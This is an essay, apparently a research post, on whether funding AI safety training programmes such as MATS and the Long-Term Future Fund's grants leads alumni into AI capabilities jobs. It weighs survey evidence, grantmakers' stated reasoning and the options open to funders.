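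Bergal's main evidence that the grants work is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% named something Bergal's team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups came first, and only six people named MATS. Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through organisations it funds, and that respondents may have had the funder in mind when they answered.

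For anyone worried about capabilities work, a bigger gap in the survey is that the team chose people whose work it valued, so someone whom a programme had pushed onto a pretraining team would probably not have received the questionnaire. Stronger evidence that these programmes change careers also makes it more plausible that they change some for the worse, and a survey of successes can't show how often.

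Bergal recommends judging capacity-building projects one at a time, and thinks a person can reasonably be sceptical of some kinds and excited about others. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, tells them apart by whether a programme mainly puts people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. Habryka called this the best short version of a judgment that doesn't really fit in one sentence.

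A funder can apply Habryka's rule before a programme has any alumni, and without estimating a caused share or an exchange rate. Most counts of capabilities jobs treat a safety researcher at Anthropic as a success, but under this rule the employer's incentives count against the programme whichever team the person joins.

MATS probably passes if "mainly" means more than half. Ryan Kidd of MATS estimated in the November 2025 discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* that 22% of its alumni worked on safety at for-profit companies and about 2% on capabilities at frontier companies. A fellowship for journalists would pass easily, while Anthropic's fellowship comes closer to failing, since over 35% of its past fellows joined the company, counting only those who went into its safety work.

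The 2% estimate is far below the 10% implied by a ratio that a MATS commenter gave four months later. Both could be right if most alumni in capabilities work are at smaller companies. A funder who worries only about the frontier could then lower its estimate of the expected harm by four-fifths. But neither estimate came with definitions, so 10% remains the safer starting point.

Habryka's rule has two weaknesses. It does not account for scale, so a programme that sends five people to frontier companies looks as bad as one that sends 500. It also leaves out what people would have done otherwise. A programme that persuaded pretraining engineers to join their employers' safety teams would fail the test, even though it had reduced the number of people doing capabilities work.

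Despite their disagreement, Bergal and Habryka partly agree on where people should work. Bergal thinks many of the people now joining larger safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by starting or joining capacity-building organisations. This advice would move people away from a frontier company, but Bergal gives it because recruiting others multiplies a person's impact, not because the company is a bad place to work.

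### Should charity train staff for rich companies?

Another objection applies whether or not alumni do capabilities work. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* suggested that a sceptic could see MATS mainly as a way to recruit and train machine-learning talent for AI companies. Money for AI safety is scarce and the companies have plenty, so it isn't obvious why charity should pay to make their hiring easier.

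The commenter saw this as part of a wider problem. An ordinary start-up learns from its customers whether its work is useful, but an AI safety nonprofit learns this mostly from its funders, the AI companies and whatever has prestige in the Bay Area, and the companies heavily influence what has prestige. The commenter also thought that the dominant view at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was close to Anthropic's. On this account, an organisation that wants to grow will drift towards work that the companies like, even if nobody intends it.

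Kidd agreed that close ties between well-paid company staff and nonprofit funders could narrow the field's ideas. To counter this, Kidd said, MATS picks some mentors specifically to widen the range of research, puts people who disagree with each other on the committee that chooses mentors, and requires people to declare conflicts of interest.

These are sensible protections against groupthink, but they don't explain why donors should pay for them. If 22% of a year's 360 fellows, or about 79 people, went on to do safety work at for-profit companies, donors would have spent about $3.1 million on them, at $39,000 each for stipend and computing. Anthropic alone spends that much on its staff in about four hours. Not all of the 22% work at frontier companies, so the subsidy to those companies is smaller than $3.1 million, but they could plainly afford to cover it themselves.

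A funder could ask companies to pay for the fellows they hire. That would end the subsidy, but the programme would then earn money from each placement and have a reason to place more fellows at companies. A funder could instead accept the subsidy because a company would train people for its own purposes anyway, as Anthropic's expanded fellowship shows.

Lawrence Chan, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, offered a different defence of charitable funding in 2023. Chan guessed that the fund's shortage of money was sending more researchers to Anthropic, because there were so few other places to do safety work. Chan knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams simply because they wanted a fairly secure job close to safety work and those were the jobs available.

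If Chan is right, charitable funding can compete with the companies for people instead of supplying the companies with them. The fund used a version of this argument to raise money. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* presented the fund as a supporter of researchers outside the major companies and a balance to those companies' influence, and estimated that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work. The argument is strongest for grants that employ people. It is weaker for a 12-week fellowship unless somebody also funds jobs for the fellows afterwards, since most of them finish the fellowship looking for one.

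### What the worry changed

The Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022. Bergal, then at the fund, did the original evaluation, and Caleb Parikh wrote the published reasons. Parikh praised MATS for creating places for junior researchers when there were very few. Parikh described only one downside, that fellows had fewer natural routes into a supervised job than interns at a research organisation would. Parikh didn't mention capabilities work.

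The fund's managers discussed the risk much more openly in 2023, when the private donor asked for reassurance. Linchuan Zhang replied that nobody could honestly give it. Zhang doubted that any project meant to improve the long-term future had much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing good, and thought that advancing capabilities more than safety was the most obvious way to do harm. Zhang fairly strongly opposed taking non-safety jobs at the big AI companies. But Zhang also wrote that possibly none of the warnings Zhang had raised about particular grants had concerned capabilities. The fund had not kept good records of which past grants did harm.

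Habryka shared the donor's worry and had tried to counteract the problem when evaluating grants, but by then he handled only a small minority of them. Chan pointed out that most of the capabilities advances by people from the AI safety community were deliberate, not side effects of safety research. That gives funders a reason to pay more attention to where alumni go than to whether their training projects might be useful to a company.

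A colleague replied to Chan that, if the fund had more money, it should still pay talented people to learn new skills. The colleague expected these grants to be more likely to advance capabilities than grants to researchers who could already get a job at Anthropic but chose not to. Funders rarely say so openly that they would accept this risk.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues write in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that the managers who commented were probably gloomier than the fund's typical manager. The report also has the fund's most explicit discussion of the risk from a particular grant. The fund paid $40,000 to turn some online research into an academic paper about steering a language model by adding to the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Zhang warned that better steering could make AI systems more profitable and speed up the development of stronger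 ones. Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right call, but described its handling of such cases as "still a work in progress". The write-up mentions no discount or condition. Because this was a research grant, it shows how the managers reasoned about the risk, but not how they treated training.

Kidd, a regrantor on Manifund, made the clearest written link between a training grant and capabilities work. In late 2024 Kidd funded a weekend version of ARENA's course in Australia, for people who couldn't leave their jobs for a month in London. Kidd wrote that any programme that makes machine-learning engineers more capable raises some concern that alumni will work on capabilities rather than safety, and concluded that the course should select applicants for their values as well as their technical skill.

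Kidd then funded the whole project and mentioned repayment only of the $3,419 for room bookings, if the organiser found a free venue. There is no sign that the concern changed the decision or the amount, and the advice about selection doesn't read as a condition of the grant.

Kidd funded the course partly because it cost only $459 to $596 per participant. A low price limits the funder's loss if the course achieves nothing, but it doesn't limit the harm if a participant uses what they learned on a pretraining team. Kidd also counted it as an advantage that Australians can easily get work visas for Britain and the United States, which would let them move to London or the Bay Area for safety jobs. The same visas would let them take capabilities jobs there. But a single weekend is unlikely to change many careers in either direction, so funding the course was still reasonable.

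The risk of losing people to AI companies made some grants larger. The Long-Term Future Fund often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Parikh defended this in 2023 by arguing that smaller grants would push some of them into private companies, and that some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. Parikh's stated concern was the good work the fund would lose, not the harm these people might do in industry, but the effect is the same as if the fund had been paying to keep them out of capabilities work. In February 2023 the fund also gave one applicant $8,200 for a project described as a move from AI capabilities to safety research.

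The Survival and Flourishing Fund is harder to assess because its recommendations combine the judgments of several people. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the nine of 12 participants who agreed to be identified. One of them, Nathan Labenz, had doubts about whether training from human feedback had done more for safety than for usefulness. Another, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, explained his choices in detail in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). He wrote that he had again given low priority to talent development because there was plenty of good direct work to fund and he expected other people to fund training. He didn't cite capabilities work, so his decision isn't an example of a funder acting on that risk.

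In 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They will give about $900,000 of the remaining money to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The other $2.8 million will go to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka recently started. The platform's first round should distribute $15 million to $25 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

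Lightcone Commons uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, in which evaluators rank the projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. A donor who fears capabilities work can give more weight to evaluators who share that fear, and one who agrees with Bergal can give them less. Donors can therefore act on very different views of the risk without first settling their disagreement. A training programme could also lose funding because of the risk without anyone recording that as the reason.

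### The evaluations nobody outside can read

The most informative documents are probably ones that Coefficient Giving has not published. In the discussion of Laura Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd, who is in a position to know about MATS, wrote that Coefficient had carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them publicly. Kidd guessed that it had done the same for its other large grantees.

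Outsiders therefore can't see what discount, if any, Coefficient applies for alumni in capabilities jobs. Its continued support for MATS doesn't show this, because a grantmaker who ignored the harm completely would approve the grant, and so would one who subtracted a tenth of the programme's value and still found it better than the alternatives. We also don't know whether the investigators assumed that nearer 2% or 10% of alumni work in capabilities, or whether they counted people whom MATS had diverted from such jobs.

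Kidd argued that Coefficient's own staff might do this work better than an independent evaluator, because Coefficient employs most of the field's experienced grantmakers and the hard questions are about AI strategy. For example, people in the field still disagree about whether training from human feedback made the world safer. Critics in the discussion replied that deciding where to give money is a different skill from measuring what a programme caused. Both points have merit, and publishing the work would let evaluation specialists check the method and AI specialists check the assumptions.

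One participant asked Coefficient to publish its analyses of grants above $10 million, saying that even rough ones would be much better than nothing. Another suggested that revealing how Coefficient makes decisions might corrupt the process, presumably because applicants would tailor their numbers to it. Privacy is also a concern, since a frank evaluation may discuss identifiable people. The Long-Term Future Fund explained many of its decisions publicly, but it omitted 13 grantees, whose grants totalled $529,819, from its 2023–24 public report at their request.

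Despite these concerns, Coefficient could publish aggregate figures: how many alumni it counted in capabilities work, what share of those cases it thought the programme had caused, and how much it subtracted for them. These figures would reveal nothing about any individual, and applicants could do little to exploit them. Coefficient has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how its career grantees track outcomes, which would be a natural place to start.

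### Four possible responses

A funder who has thought about the risk can dismiss it as small, discount the programme's estimated value, attach conditions to the grant, or decline to fund the programme.

| Response | Beliefs that justify it | Closest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the risk | Alumni hardly affect the pace of AI, and the programme adds many people to safety | Bergal's reply to readers |
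| Discount the estimate | The harm is big enough to change how the programme compares with other grants | None for capabilities work |
| Attach conditions | The programme can influence where alumni go, or the funder needs better data | Kidd's advice on selection, which wasn't binding |
| Decline | The harm exceeds the good, or other grants would do more good | The private donor in 2023 |

A funder who accepts the central estimates can reasonably ignore the risk that alumni will take capabilities jobs. If ten capabilities hires cancel out the benefit of one safety hire, the harm from MATS alumni is just over 1% of the benefit. That figure excludes the small chance that an alumnus will found a new AI company, so a funder can ignore ordinary hires and still look closely at a programme that encourages participants to start companies.

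A discount of 1% can change a decision only if an application is almost exactly at the funder's minimum standard. Other considerations affect decisions far more. When the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard at the end of 2022 because money was short, Bergal calculated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The discount's small effect may be why funders so often mention capabilities work in their written rationales and then approve the grant in full.

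Funders do sometimes publish large discounts for other risks. In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund paid $72,827 for a workshop in Japan run by Conjecture, an AI safety company. Parikh had doubts about giving Conjecture more influence, and suspected that the grant might only free up money for its less valuable projects. Parikh cut the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness by about three quarters for these reasons, and still recommended it. For capabilities hires to reduce the value of MATS by three quarters, each one would have to do enough harm to offset the benefit of six safety hires.

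Written estimates of any kind are uncommon. One of the fund's managers guessed in 2023 that they made explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants, and another more often compared an application with a typical grant near the minimum standard. A manager who works this way may well consider capabilities work, but nobody can check how much weight they give it.

Grant conditions make sense for a funder who thinks the harm matters and the programme can reduce it. The least risky is a requirement to report what jobs alumni hold at fixed dates, because it turns no one away and would improve every later decision. Coefficient is well placed to ask for this as the largest funder of MATS. A requirement to select for motivation is riskier because it may also turn away good safety researchers.

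Financial penalties for alumni would probably achieve little. If a funder required fellows to repay their $15,000 stipend for taking a capabilities job within two years, someone who joined a frontier company on $550,000 a year would earn that back in ten days. The rule might also deter applicants who were unsure of their plans, including some who would have ended up in safety.

The case for caution is strongest for brief programmes. One participant in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* helped recruit people at AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020. The recruiter's most obvious success was someone who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, that person quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so in 2025.

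The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but called such efforts "low-information, high-leverage bets". A conversation can redirect someone's career, yet the person who starts it knows little about the other person's judgment or goals. The people who are easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most easily confused about what would help. MATS staff have 12 weeks to get to know their fellows, while the organisers of a weekend course have two days, so funders of short courses have more reason to ask how the organisers choose participants and what happens to them afterwards.

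Kidd replied that OpenAI had a better reputation among people in AI safety at the time of the workshops, and that some companies MATS alumni join now might later look as bad. If so, a funder could count a placement as a success this year and regret it in three years.

A funder needs much stronger beliefs to decline a grant because of the harm from capabilities work than to decline it because something else looks better. Suppose a programme has eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, and is responsible for the same share of both kinds of job. For the programme to do more harm than good, each capabilities hire would have to do more harm than eight safety hires do good, and few people believe an ordinary engineer does that much harm.

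The threshold is much lower for a funder who thinks safety jobs at AI companies are harmful too. Suppose, of 100 alumni, 22 work on safety at such companies, 58 do safety work elsewhere and 10 do capabilities work. If each of the 22 does as much harm as each of the 10, the programme does more harm than good once each of these 32 people cancels out the good done by just under two of the 58. A funder's view of company safety teams can therefore matter more to this decision than the number of alumni in capabilities.

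A funder who declines an application should also ask what the applicants would do instead. If Chan is right that people join capabilities teams partly because they can't find paid safety work, refusing to fund that work would push some of them into the capabilities jobs the funder wanted them to avoid. This is a weaker reason to fund another introductory course, which adds candidates for safety jobs without adding jobs. A funder worried about capabilities work might therefore do better to pay for research posts outside AI companies than to only cut training.
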